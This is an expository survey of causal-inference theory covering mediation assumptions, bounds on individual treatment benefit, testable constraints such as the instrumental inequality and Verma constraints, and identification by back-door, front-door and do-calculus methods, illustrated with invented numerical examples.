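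As Robins and Richardson present it, Pearl's defence of the independence assumption is that potential outcomes of different variables are dependent only if the variables share a cause, and the modeller should include shared causes in the graph. Each noise variable then represents omitted factors that affect only that variable, so there is no reason to expect the noise variables to be related. In the smoking example, the gene variant affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. Someone who knew about it would add a node for it, and the noise variables could be independent in the larger graph.

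Pearl's argument is a good one when the modeller knows how the system works. Shpitser and colleagues note that anyone who writes a simulation naturally draws a separate random number for each equation, so the assumption is true of the simulation. The argument helps much less with blood pressure. An omitted common cause normally leaves some trace, such as a difference between what happens when people have high blood pressure and what happens when an experimenter raises it. The gene variant leaves no trace, so a modeller who hasn't already heard of it has no evidence of it. Pearl's argument explains what the assumption means and when it would be reasonable, but gives no evidence that it holds in a particular study.

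Robins and Richardson do not endorse the strictest form of their objection, which would accept only claims that experiments can check. Many of those experiments are impossible or unethical. The experiments also require participants who resemble the people in the observational data, and they rely on the untestable assumption that the intervention changes only its target.

Pearl answered the objection with a case in which the natural direct effect corresponds to an experiment, and Robins and Richardson showed that this case relies on splitting the treatment into parts. Suppose that smoking raises blood pressure only through nicotine, and affects the heart in other ways only through the rest of the smoke. A nicotine-free cigarette would then leave blood pressure at M(0) while delivering the rest of the smoke. Nicotine and the other components always occur together in ordinary data, but Robins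 and Richardson prove that even the single-world model yields the mediation formula if the graph has separate nodes for the two parts. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could test the formula's prediction. If the gene variant existed, the trial would find a heart attack rate of 7.9% instead of 5.8%.

Another option is to change the question, and *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) discusses several ways to do so. One is to give each smoker a blood pressure status drawn at random from the distribution among people who stopped, instead of that person's own M(0). An experimenter could in principle do this, and the mean outcome would be 5.8% with or without the gene variant. But the answer no longer describes what would happen if each person kept the blood pressure they would have had without smoking.

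### How many people benefit?

Assuming independent noise strongly restricts how one variable's list of potential outcomes relates to another's, but it doesn't restrict the entries within a list, which determine what a treatment does to an individual.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the difference between average and individual effects with a bet. A player who will win $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip calls heads, and the coin lands tails. On average, calling heads rather than tails makes no difference, but given how this coin fell, calling tails would have won the player $10,000.

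Suppose a randomised trial finds P(Y = 1) = 0.8 with treatment and 0.4 without it, the same rates as in the shoe example. Let b be the share of people who benefit (Y = 1 only if treated) and h the share who are harmed (Y = 1 only if untreated). The difference between the two arms gives b − h = 0.4, and h cannot be negative, so b is at least 0.4. Everyone who benefits has Y = 1 with treatment, as a share of 0.8 do, and Y = 0 without it, as a share of 0.6 do, so b is at most 0.6. Therefore b can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and h anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

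A larger trial would not narrow this range. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, explain that randomisation determines the distribution of each potential outcome separately but not their joint distribution. In their example, two groups of patients each have a 60% survival rate with treatment and 40% without it. Treatment saves 20% of the first group and harms nobody, while in the second group it saves 50% and kills 30% who would otherwise have lived. The average effect and every other trial result would be the same in both groups.

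To get a single value for b, researchers have to assume something about how the two potential outcomes are related. b is 0.4 if treatment never harms anyone (monotonicity), and 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48 if the two outcomes are independent.

De Lara shows how much such assumptions can change the prediction for one person. Two of the models of the dose trial fit every experiment equally well. One always adds the noise U to the curve m(t) = 10·sin(πt/14), while the other subtracts it at doses above 5. Alice received a dose of 4 and ended up with health 5. The two models give different answers for what her health would have been at a dose of 6.

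The curve gives m(4) = 7.82 and m(6) = 9.75, so Alice's U is 5 − 7.82 = −2.82 in both models. Her health at dose 6 would have been 9.75 − 2.82 = 6.93 in the model that always adds U, and 9.75 + 2.82 = 12.57 in the model that switches the sign. Alice did unusually badly at dose 4, and at dose 6 she would still be near the bottom of the population in the first model but near the top in the second.

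De Lara's third model gives each patient a random curve, with similar noise at similar doses. If the noise at doses 4 and 6 has a correlation of 0.61, Alice's health at dose 6 would have been normally distributed around 8.04, with a standard deviation of 0.80. For De Lara, the analyst has to choose among these models because no data can distinguish them. De Lara therefore proposes specifying the relation between potential outcomes separately from the parts of the model that experiments can check. Simply adding U to the equation, which can look like a neutral default, assumes that every patient keeps the same rank at every dose.

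### Does each person have a fixed response?

All three models assume that the dose and the noise together determine health. Every structural equation is deterministic in this way, although its noise may stand for facts that nobody will ever measure. The lemma in the previous section shows that this form can reproduce any distribution, but not that each person really has a fixed response to a treatment they never received.

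The statistician Philip Dawid objected to this in 2000. He called counterfactuals of this kind "metaphysical" because no observation could refute them, and argued that causal analysis should confine itself to the results of interventions. His alternative uses only probabilities and conditional independence to describe how outcomes depend on decisions, with no second, unobserved outcome for each person. That is enough for deciding whether to offer the course or the drug to a population. De Lara answers that people also ask about harm, credit and individual fairness, which are often defined by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise.

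A middle position keeps counterfactuals but gives up determinism. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, traces it partly to the reply that Robins and Sander Greenland published alongside Dawid's article. They considered a model in which all the causes together determine only the probability of each outcome for a person with treatment and without it. To obtain a joint distribution, they assumed that the outcomes with and without treatment are independent given those causes, as Dawid had in his own proposal.

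*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies the share who benefit, and related quantities, in a general class of such models that Beckers had introduced earlier. Each variable has a probability distribution given its causes, instead of a function. To answer a counterfactual question, the model keeps the observed outcome if the causes stay the same and draws a new one at random if they change. When there are no unobserved causes, this gives a definite answer where the deterministic model gives a range. For the trial above, the share who benefit is again 0.48.

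The definite answer comes from assuming that the list of causes is complete. Watson and Beckers prove that, once unobserved causes are allowed, deterministic and nondeterministic models permit exactly the same joint distributions of X, Y(0) and Y(1) for a binary treatment X and a binary outcome. These three variables have eight possible combinations. Given any probabilities for the eight, we can build a deterministic model with that distribution by adding an unobserved variable that has one value per combination, with the same probabilities, and determines all three variables. Conversely, a deterministic model is a nondeterministic one in which every probability is 0 or 1. With no further assumptions, the share who benefit can again be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

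The two kinds of model give different answers when we restrict the probabilities. One such restriction is that treatment never lowers anyone's chance of a good outcome, whatever their unobserved causes. In a deterministic model, every chance is 0 or 1, so under this restriction treatment harms nobody and the share who benefit is 0.4. In a nondeterministic model, Watson and Beckers' formula puts that share between 0.4 and about 0.53.

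To interpret the upper end, suppose that treatment is certain to work for 40% of people, who would otherwise be certain to have a bad outcome, while the other 60% have a two-thirds chance of a good outcome with or without it. The overall rates are 0.8 and 0.4, as required. Treatment doesn't change the chances of the 60%, but their outcomes with and without it can still differ by chance. Two-ninths of them have a good outcome with treatment and a bad one without it, and for another two-ninths it is the reverse. The model counts the first group as benefiting from treatment and the second as harmed by it, so in total 0.53 of the population benefits and 0.13 is harmed.

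This matters for a current dispute in medicine. One proposal, which draws on work by Scott Mueller and Pearl, is to treat patients only if the share who benefit is more than, say, three times the share who are harmed. Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive, and point out that the two shares are generally unknown. Watson and Beckers consider a trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%. Under the proposed rule, doctors would treat if fewer than 14% of patients are harmed. The trial data alone are compatible with harm to as many as 21%. Adding hypothetical data on patients who chose their own treatment lowers this limit to 16%, so it is still unclear whether to treat. Assuming that treatment never reduces anyone's chance of recovery lowers the limit to 11.5%, and doctors following the rule would then treat.

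The data can contradict that last assumption, which requires the overall recovery rate among patients who chose for themselves whether to be treated to lie between the two trial rates. Passing this check shows only that some model satisfying the assumption fits the data. Whether treatment ever lowers an individual patient's chance of recovery depends on unmeasured causes, so the doctor has to judge it on medical grounds.

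## Which data and which systems does the model exclude?

When the modeller measures every variable and the noise is independent, observed data can conflict with a nonparametric structural equation model only by lacking a conditional independence that the missing arrows imply. Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (first published in 1995), notes that these independences capture every constraint on the data. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no such independences, so no data set can contradict it.

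The running example, X1 → Y → X2 ← X3, has arrows between three of its six pairs of variables. The three missing arrows imply that

- X3 is independent of X1 and Y taken together;
- X1 is independent of X2 given Y and X3.

Every other independence implied by d-separation in this graph follows from these two. If all four variables are binary, an unrestricted joint distribution has 15 free parameters. The graph leaves 8: one each for X1 and X3, two for Y given X1, and four for X2 given Y and X3. It therefore imposes seven equations on the joint distribution. Whatever its functions, the model would be false if X3 and Y had a correlation of 0.3 in the whole population, or if X1 still helped to predict X2 among units with the same Y and X3.

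Dependent noise could save it, as when two variables share a hidden cause, but hidden causes can't explain everything.

### The instrumental inequality

Suppose a trial randomly assigns people to a drug (Z = 1) or to no drug (Z = 0), and some of them ignore their assignment. X records whether a person takes the drug and Y whether the person recovers. Health-conscious people may be more likely to take the drug and also more likely to recover, so a hidden variable U affects both:

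X = g(Z, U),  Y = h(X, U),  with Z independent of U.

Economists call Z an instrument. It affects Y only through X, and it shares no hidden cause with either.

This graph implies no independence among Z, X and Y. Z affects Y through X, and holding X fixed opens a path through U, because X is a collider between Z and U. Pearl nevertheless found a limit on the data when the variables are discrete. For any value x and any two assignments z and z′, the model gives

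P(x, Y=0 | z) + P(x, Y=1 | z′) = Σᵤ P(u) · [P(x | z, u) · P(Y=0 | x, u) + P(x | z′, u) · P(Y=1 | x, u)].

Both P(x | z, u) and P(x | z′, u) are at most 1, so the bracket is at most P(Y=0 | x, u) + P(Y=1 | x, u), which is 1. The left-hand side is the average of the bracket over u, so it is also at most 1. If Y has more than two values, the same argument gives the general form of the instrumental inequality, which is that for every x, the sum over y of max_z P(x, y | z) is at most 1.

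Now suppose the trial finds P(X=0, Y=0 | Z=0) = 0.7 and P(X=0, Y=1 | Z=1) = 0.6. The sum is 1.3, so no functions g and h and no hidden variable U can produce these data.

Of the people in the trial assigned no drug, 70% went without it and did not recover. Of those assigned the drug, 60% went without it and recovered. Random assignment makes the two arms samples of the same population. If assignment matters only through the drug, at least 70% of that population would fail to recover without the drug and at least 60% would recover without it, which is impossible because the two groups cannot overlap. So at least 30% of people must go without the drug under either assignment and have an outcome that depends on the assignment.

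An investigator who trusts the randomisation should conclude that assignment affects recovery directly, perhaps because the offer of treatment encourages people. If a placebo rules out a direct effect, Pearl concludes instead that assignment and the hidden causes are dependent.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a variable is an instrument, because a small direct effect stays well within the limit. Pearl describes a stricter test for trials in which nobody does the opposite of what they are told. In such a trial, anyone who would refuse the drug if offered it would also go without it if not offered it. P(X=0, Y=1 | Z=1) therefore cannot exceed P(X=0, Y=1 | Z=0), and the same holds for Y=0.

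When all three variables are binary, every distribution that satisfies the inequality can come from a valid instrument. *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs* (2012) notes that this fails when the instrument has three values. Sachs, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models*, give a method for finding all the constraints in a class of discrete models. In the binary trial, four functions from Z to X and four from X to Y give 16 types of people. Each of the eight probabilities P(x, y | z) is a sum of the shares of certain types. Because the shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1, the eight probabilities lie in a region with flat sides. Standard software converts that region into a list of inequalities and equations.

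The list is certain to be complete if each group of variables linked by hidden causes has only one such cause. Sachs and colleagues mention a "triangle" that doesn't meet this condition, in which three variables A, B and C have no arrows between them and each pair shares its own hidden cause. Even this graph excludes some data, such as A, B and C all being copies of the same fair coin flip. A and B share only one hidden cause, so if they always agree, that cause alone must determine A. By the same reasoning, the cause that A shares with C must also determine A alone. The two causes are independent, so A could not vary.

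### Continuous treatments

The derivation of the instrumental inequality relies on P(x | z, u) being at most 1. If the treatment is continuous, a probability density replaces this probability, and a density can be arbitrarily large. Pearl conjectured that every distribution would then be compatible with a valid instrument, and Gunsilius (2018) proved this in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*.

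We can hide the instrument's direct effect inside U. Suppose Z lies between 0 and 1, the dose X is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever Z is, and Z affects Y directly, so Z is not a valid instrument. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let X be Z + U with any whole-number part dropped. With Z = 0.3 and U = 0.9, for example, X is 0.2. X is then uniform for every Z, as required. But X and U together determine Z, since 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, and adding 1 gives 0.3. We can therefore rewrite any equation for Y in terms of X and Z as one in terms of X and U, and Z then formally qualifies as a valid instrument.

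Pearl credits this device to the statistician Steffen Lauritzen. Gunsilius extends the result to every case where no single dose has positive probability given Z. In these cases, no test can reject invalid instruments more often than it rejects valid ones, even with infinite data. Grouping the doses into "low" and "high" would not restore the test, because assignment could still affect recovery by changing the dose within a group.

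The functions in the general proof jump almost everywhere, so the slightest change in Z can raise or lower a person's dose. Gunsilius shows that the instrument becomes testable in principle if we either rule out such jumps or assume that the treatment never falls as Z rises. Practical tests based on these conditions alone will usually have little power, but a modeller who wants to check an instrument for a continuous treatment has to restrict the functions somehow.

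### Verma constraints

A model with hidden causes can also require the data to satisfy equations that are not independences. The standard example, which Verma and Pearl described in 1990, has four measured variables, A → B → C → D, and a hidden cause U of B and D. Evans (2015), in *Margins of discrete Bayesian networks*, interprets it as a medical study. A is a randomised first treatment, B is an early outcome, C is a second treatment that doctors choose based on B, and D is the final outcome. U is the patient's underlying health.

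Tian and Pearl (2013), in *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, derive the constraint from the factorisation

P(a, b, c, d) = P(a) · P(c | b) · Σᵤ P(u) · P(b | a, u) · P(d | c, u).

Divide both sides by P(a) · P(c | b). The left-hand side becomes P(b | a) · P(d | a, b, c), which contains only measured variables. Then add up over the values of b. On the right-hand side the probabilities P(b | a, u) add up to 1 and drop out. For a binary B, this leaves

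P(B=0 | a) · P(d | a, B=0, c) + P(B=1 | a) · P(d | a, B=1, c) = Σᵤ P(u) · P(d | c, u).

The right-hand side does not contain a, so the left-hand side must be the same for every a. Here are some invented figures for patients who received the second treatment, where B = 1 means early improvement:

| | Share with early improvement | Recovery without early improvement | Recovery with early improvement | Weighted average |
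|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first treatment | 50% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| First treatment | 80% | 20% | 70% | 60% |

The shares come from all patients in each arm, and the recovery rates come from those who then received the second treatment. Recovery looks worse after the first treatment in both groups, although the graph has no arrow from A to D. The treatment moves some patients of middling health into the group that improves early, which lowers the average health of both groups. The weighted averages are equal, as the graph implies. If the 70% were 90%, the second average would be 76%, and the data would be inconsistent with the graph.

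The weighted average is what the recovery rate would be if doctors gave everyone the second treatment regardless of early improvement, so the constraint tests whether the first treatment affects recovery in any other way. If the graph also had an arrow from A to D, the only independence it implied would still be that A is independent of C given B. Tian and Pearl point out that a learning algorithm based only on independences could not tell the two graphs apart.

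*Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017) shows that Verma constraints are ordinary independences in a modified distribution, here the one left after dividing out the doctors' rule for C. Evans proves that, for discrete variables, these generalised independences are the only equations that a graph with hidden variables imposes, although there may be inequalities too. If A, B, C and D are binary and U can have any number of values, the equations reduce the number of free parameters from 15 to 11. Assuming that U is also binary reduces it to 10, which excludes data that the graph permits.

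*Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (2026) rewrote Verma constraints as conditions on weighted averages of the observed data. This makes them conditional moment restrictions, a class of models that statisticians already study.

### Bell experiments

Some experiments in physics contradict the model with the graph that its users would normally draw. Gill (2022), in *Bell's theorem is an exercise in the statistical theory of causality*, describes two distant observers, Alice and Bob, who each choose one of two settings on a device and read one of two outcomes. They do this so quickly that no signal travelling at the speed of light could carry one person's setting to the other before the outcomes appear. Let S and T be Alice's and Bob's settings, and A and B their outcomes. The usual graph gives

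A = f(S, Λ),  B = g(T, Λ),  with Λ independent of S and T,

where the hidden variable Λ stands for whatever the two devices have in common, together with any noise.

The conflict is easiest to see in a game. Alice and Bob win if their outcomes agree, except that when both settings are 1 the outcomes must differ. In each round, Λ determines four potential outcomes: A(0), A(1), B(0) and B(1). To win whatever the settings, they would need

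A(0) = B(0),  A(0) = B(1),  A(1) = B(0),  A(1) ≠ B(1).

The first three conditions make all four values equal, which contradicts the last. At least one of the four combinations of settings therefore loses, so the chance of winning with random settings is at most 75%. This limit holds for every f and g, so leaving the functions unrestricted doesn't raise it. *On the physics of nested Markov models* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) explains that quantum theory allows up to (2 + √2)/4, or about 85%. Experiments have exceeded the classical limits. *A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* (2023) concludes that no classical causal model can explain the results if influences travel no faster than light and the experimenters choose their settings freely.

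The model can fit the data if we change the graph so that Bob's setting affects Alice's outcome directly, or so that a hidden cause influences both the settings and the outcomes. But in the data Alice's outcome is independent of Bob's setting. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, show that these alternatives explain that independence only through fine-tuning, with influences that happen to cancel exactly. They also point out that data that violate the Bell limits can have the same independences as data that respect them, so learning algorithms that look only at independences cannot detect the violation.

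Quantum causal models keep the graph and change what the hidden node represents. In *Experimental nonclassicality in a causal network without assuming freedom of choice* (2022), the source sends a pair of systems in a joint quantum state instead of two copies of a random variable. Zhang and Wang prove that Verma constraints still hold after this change, and even in more general physical theories; Bell's inequalities no longer hold. Pearl regards the instrumental inequality as a variant of Bell's, since both limit how much correlation a hidden common cause can produce. The classical model is the relevant one for a drug trial or a job-training programme.

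### When one equation cannot change alone

The model also excludes any system that does not fit part of its definition, even though the mismatch may not be detectable from observed data.

A standard example of a system without autonomy is the carburettor, which mixes fuel with air in older car engines. The shape of its chamber helps determine how both fuel flow and air flow respond to the pedal, so reshaping the chamber to change the fuel equation also changes the air equation.

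The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that causality can exist without autonomy (or "modularity"), which Pearl and several economists and philosophers treat as a feature of all causal systems. Two of those philosophers, Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, had also tried to derive the causal Markov condition, which underlies the independences in the graph, from assumptions about intervention. Cartwright rejects both modularity and the derivation in her commentary *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2009, first published in 2002). Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, concede that the commentary exposed gaps in their argument, which they then reconstruct.

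Pearl replies that replacing an equation is an operation on the model, and that it does not require anyone to be able to alter the physical mechanism on its own. This saves the definition, but Shpitser and colleagues observe that if removing an equation need not correspond to an actual intervention, it is unclear whether the result predicts anything, or how anyone could check the prediction.

Cartwright seems right that autonomy is not a general truth about causes. But a modeller needs it only for the system being modelled, and can sometimes restore it by adding a variable. If the shape of the chamber is a variable in both the fuel equation and the air equation, reshaping the chamber changes that variable and leaves both equations unchanged. This works only if the modeller knows which part the two mechanisms share.

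### Interventions with several versions

do(X = x) assumes that setting X to x has one definite result for each unit. Wang and colleagues give obesity, defined as a body mass index above 30, as a classic example of a treatment that is not well defined. Suppose we ask how a person's risk of heart disease would change if their index fell from 32 to 28. The person could take up running, have stomach surgery, start smoking or develop cancer. All of these can lower the index, and they have very different effects on the heart. The potential outcome Y(28) therefore has no single value, and consistency, which links potential outcomes to data, has nothing definite to refer to.

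One repair is to replace the vague treatment with a specific one, such as a particular diet or operation. Body mass index can then stay in the graph as a measured variable that nobody intervenes on. Shpitser and colleagues note that some versions of Robins's model allow interventions on only some of the variables and define causal effects only for those. This repair leaves the original question about obesity unanswered, but that question had no single answer without a specified method of weight loss.

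### Interference between units

In the equations so far, a person's outcome depends only on that person's own causes and noise. This assumption fails for vaccines, because vaccinating one person also protects the people around them. In an invented example, half of a town gets a vaccine, and 2% of vaccinated and 6% of unvaccinated people then catch the disease. In a similar town without the vaccine, 20% catch it. Comparing the two groups within the first town suggests that the vaccine lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, but the programme lowered it by 18 points for vaccinated people and by 14 for unvaccinated people.

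The risk without vaccination is 6% in one town and 20% in the other, so the potential outcome Y(0) depends on whether other people are vaccinated. Wang and colleagues call this "interference". Each person's equation then has to include other people's treatments. In a group of ten people who can all infect one another, each person has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 potential outcomes instead of two.

Nobody can learn that many without further assumptions. A common one is that a person's outcome depends only on their own vaccination and on the share of neighbours who are vaccinated. Another option is to treat whole towns as the units and randomise the vaccine between them, which works if few infections cross between towns.

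### Feedback without a unique solution

Infection can also run in both directions between two people, which puts a loop in the graph. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives two small systems that show the problems this can cause. They can be pictured as two shops that each base their price on the other's. If each shop charges what the other charges, any common price satisfies both equations, and the model doesn't determine which one. If the first shop charges £1 more than the second while the second still matches the first, no pair of prices satisfies both equations.

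A system can also have exactly one solution until somebody intervenes. Let

X = Y + W,  Y = X,  W = X − N.

The first two equations force W to be 0, so X and Y both equal N. If we set W to 1, the remaining equations are X = Y + 1 and Y = X, which contradict each other. If we set W to 0 instead, X and Y can take any common value.

Bongers and colleagues propose restricting attention to "simple" models, in which every subset of the equations has exactly one solution for its own variables, given the noise and the other variables. For example, two shops form a simple model if each sets its price at half the other's price plus a noise term: P1 = 0.5·P2 + N1 and P2 = 0.5·P1 + N2. Every pair of noise values then gives exactly one pair of prices. If both noise values are £3, both prices are £6. Simple models have a well-defined distribution under every intervention, but d-separation can imply independences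 that do not hold in them, so in general a weaker rule called σ-separation replaces it.

The other repair is to add time to the model. If each shop sets today's price by looking at yesterday's prices, the graph has no loop. The modeller then needs data on how prices move from day to day, which may not exist.

### Equilibria that depend on the starting point

*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) describes a chemical reaction with an equilibrium. No structural equation model of the reaction's variables can fully represent that equilibrium, even one with loops and dependent noise. A substance S flows in at a constant rate and binds to an enzyme E to form a complex C. The complex either splits back into S and E or releases a product P and frees the enzyme. The product drains away.

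Let the letters stand for concentrations and the k's for fixed rates. At equilibrium nothing changes any more, which gives one equation for each substance:

S = (k₀ + k₋₁C) / (k₁E)

E = (k₋₁ + k₂)C / (k₁S)

C = k₁SE / (k₋₁ + k₂)

P = k₂C / k₃

The equations for E and C are the same equation solved for different variables, so there are only three independent equations for the four unknowns. With the rates that Blom and colleagues use in a simulation (k₀ = 0.4, k₋₁ = 0.3, k₁ = 1, k₂ = 1.1 and k₃ = 0.5), one solution has S = 0.80 and E = 0.64, and another has S = 0.31 and E = 1.64. C is 0.36 and P is 0.80 in both. Which solution occurs depends on the total amount of enzyme, free and bound (E + C). The reaction doesn't change this total, so it keeps its starting value, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

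Blom and colleagues prove that writing the starting value into one of the equations cannot work. If an experimenter holds E, C and P fixed, S settles at the level where its gains balance its losses, wherever it started. The structural equation for S has to give that level, so it cannot contain the starting amounts. The same argument applies to each of the other three variables.

The definition requires every equation to belong to one variable and to hold unless someone intervenes on that variable. The law that C + E stays constant violates this rule because it belongs to two variables, and an intervention on either one breaks it.

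Blom and colleagues propose "causal constraints models", which list equations together with the interventions under which each one holds. In a market, for example, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. The ideal gas law, which ties the pressure of a gas in a sealed container to its temperature, holds under every intervention. A structural model would have to include the law twice, as an equation for pressure and again as an equation for temperature, and an intervention that replaced both equations could set physically impossible combinations of the two. In a causal constraints model, an intervention that sets an impossible combination has no solution.

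These models do not yet have a graph from which a user could read off independences. In the enzyme example, a simpler option is to leave out the complex C if nobody needs to intervene on it. This gives ordinary structural equations for S, E and P, with the starting amount of enzyme in the equation for E. These equations correctly predict the equilibrium under every intervention on these three substances.

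## If the graph is known, which causal effects can be calculated?

Suppose a modeller has the right graph and unlimited data on the measured variables, but doesn't know any of the functions. Some causal effects still have only one possible value, and these are called identifiable. By Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, an effect is identifiable if it has the same value in any two models that satisfy the modeller's assumptions and produce the same distribution of data, however different their functions are.

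### Removing a factor

With independent noise, the Markov factorisation for degree status L, enrolment A and later work Y in the job-training programme is

P(l, a, y) = P(l) · P(a | l) · P(y | a, l).

Setting A to a replaces the equation for enrolment. By autonomy, the other two equations stay as they were, and so do their factors. Only P(a | l) drops out:

P(l, y | do(a)) = P(l) · P(y | a, l).

The truncated factorisation gives the distribution after an intervention for any graph whose variables are all measured. It is the product of the factors of the variables that were not set, with the set values filled in. Survey data can supply every factor, so the distribution can be calculated without running the experiment. Wang and colleagues trace the formula to Robins's 1986 paper, which called it the g-formula, and note that other researchers later rediscovered it independently.

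Adding up over l gives the back-door formula:

P(y | do(a)) = Σₗ P(l) · P(y | a, l).

Suppose that half the population has a degree, and that 80% of people with a degree enrol, compared with 20% of people without one. The chance of having work is 0.2 + 0.2A + 0.4L. In the raw data, 72% of those who enrolled have work and 28% of those who did not, a difference of 44 percentage points. The formula instead gives people with and without degrees the same weights under both settings of A:

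P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.6

P(Y=1 | do(A=0)) = 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.4

The effect is 20 points. The other 24 points of the raw difference arise because people who enrol are more likely to have a degree.

### Choosing what to adjust for

In a larger graph, the modeller does not need to measure every variable. A back-door path is a path from the treatment to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. The back-door formula gives the correct causal effect when applied to any set of variables that blocks every such path and contains no descendants of the treatment.

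The ban on descendants matters in the running example, X1 → Y → X2 ← X3. There are no back-door paths from X1 to Y, so a regression of Y on X1 alone correctly gives an effect of 1. Adding X2 to the regression lowers the coefficient of X1 to 2/3. X2 is an effect of Y, so among units with the same X2, those with a higher X1 tend to have a lower NY, which offsets part of X1's effect on Y.

Back-door adjustment also works in the "simple" feedback models described in the previous section, if σ-separation replaces d-separation. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar, 2026) gives a medical example in which income, lifestyle and health influence one another before treatment. An analyst can adjust for all three without working out which came first.

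### Every relevant combination must occur

The back-door formula needs P(y | a, l) for every l in the population. The data supply this only if some people with that l receive treatment a. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, define this condition, positivity, as a non-zero probability of the action for every combination of confounders that occurs. Other authors call it "overlap".

Suppose the programme admits only people with a degree, so nobody can observe how people without one would do after the course. If q is their unknown chance of finding work after it, P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) is 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · q, which can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. The effect could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percentage points, and a larger survey under the same admission rule would not narrow that range. Zivich and colleagues distinguish this deterministic failure from a stochastic one, where people in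 some group can receive the treatment but nobody in the sample happened to, which a larger sample can fix.

Adjusting for more variables can remove confounding, but *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) notes that it also makes overlap harder to achieve, because each treatment must then occur in more combinations of the variables' values. Overlap can also fail because patients receive two treatments together, as with surgery and anaesthesia, whose effects *Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (2025) tries to separate. With continuous variables, no exact value has positive probability, so the overlap condition has to be stated in terms of densities. Even then, according to *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026), the data need not determine the effect at every value.

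### The front-door formula

A causal effect can sometimes be identified despite hidden confounding. For example, suppose that unmeasured motivation, U, affects both enrolment in a course, A, and finding work, Y. Suppose also that the course helps people find work only by giving them a certificate, M, and that motivation affects who gets a certificate only through enrolment. The graph is A → M → Y, with U → A and U → Y.

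The effect of A on M needs no adjustment, because the only other path between them, A ← U → Y ← M, is blocked at the collider Y. The effect of M on Y has one back-door path, M ← A ← U → Y, and adjusting for A blocks it. Since A affects Y only through M, we can chain the two effects together:

P(y | do(a)) = Σₘ P(m | a) · Σₐ′ P(a′) · P(y | a′, m).

This is the front-door formula. Here are some invented figures for a population in which half of people enrol:

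| | Share with a certificate | Work without a certificate | Work with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Did not enrol | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Overall, 68% of those who enrolled have work, compared with 23% of the rest. But enrolling raises the chance of a certificate by 50 points, and a certificate raises the chance of work by 30 points in both rows. The effect of enrolling on the chance of work is therefore 0.5 · 0.3, or 15 points, rather than the 45-point difference in the raw data.

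The calculation assumes that there is no arrow from A directly to Y and none from U to M. The second assumption is doubtful here, because motivated people are probably more likely to finish the course. The graph implies no independences among A, M and Y, so a test of independence on these data could not show that the assumption is wrong.

### The rules of do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). Each rule applies when X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph after certain arrows are deleted.

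| Rule | What it allows | Arrows to delete before checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dropping the observation z from P(y \| do(x), z, w) | Those into X |
| 2 | Replacing do(z) with the observation z in P(y \| do(x), do(z), w) | Those into X and those out of Z |
| 3 | Dropping do(z) from P(y \| do(x), do(z), w) | Those into X, and those into every member of Z that is not then an ancestor of W |

In the running example, rule 2 gives P(y | do(x1)) = P(y | x1), because deleting the arrow out of X1 leaves no path from X1 to Y. Rule 3 gives P(y | do(x2)) = P(y), because deleting the arrows into X2 leaves no path from X2 to Y.

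To derive the back-door formula, we first split P(y | do(a)) into Σₗ P(y | do(a), l) · P(l | do(a)). Rule 2 then turns the first factor into P(y | a, l), and rule 3 turns the second into P(l). The result, Σₗ P(y | a, l) · P(l), contains no do(·), so we can calculate it from observational data.

### What completeness means

*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012; first published in 2006) proves that if an effect is identifiable from the graph and the observed distribution, some sequence of these rules yields a formula for it. Shpitser and Pearl proved the same result independently. The rules do not specify the order in which to apply them, but the ID algorithm gives a mechanical way to find the formula.

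*When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) describes the modern form of the ID algorithm. The algorithm splits the effect into pieces, one for each group of variables linked by hidden causes. It tries to obtain each piece by removing the other variables one at a time. It can remove a variable unless one of that variable's descendants is linked to it through hidden causes. To remove a variable, the algorithm divides the distribution by that variable's probability given its non-descendants, then deletes the arrows into it. Deleting arrows never prevents a later removal, so the algorithm never has to backtrack.

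In the front-door graph, the algorithm cannot remove A first, because Y is a descendant of A and shares the hidden cause U with it. To get the piece for Y, the algorithm first removes M, which deletes the arrow from A to M. Y is then no longer a descendant of A, so the algorithm can remove A as well.

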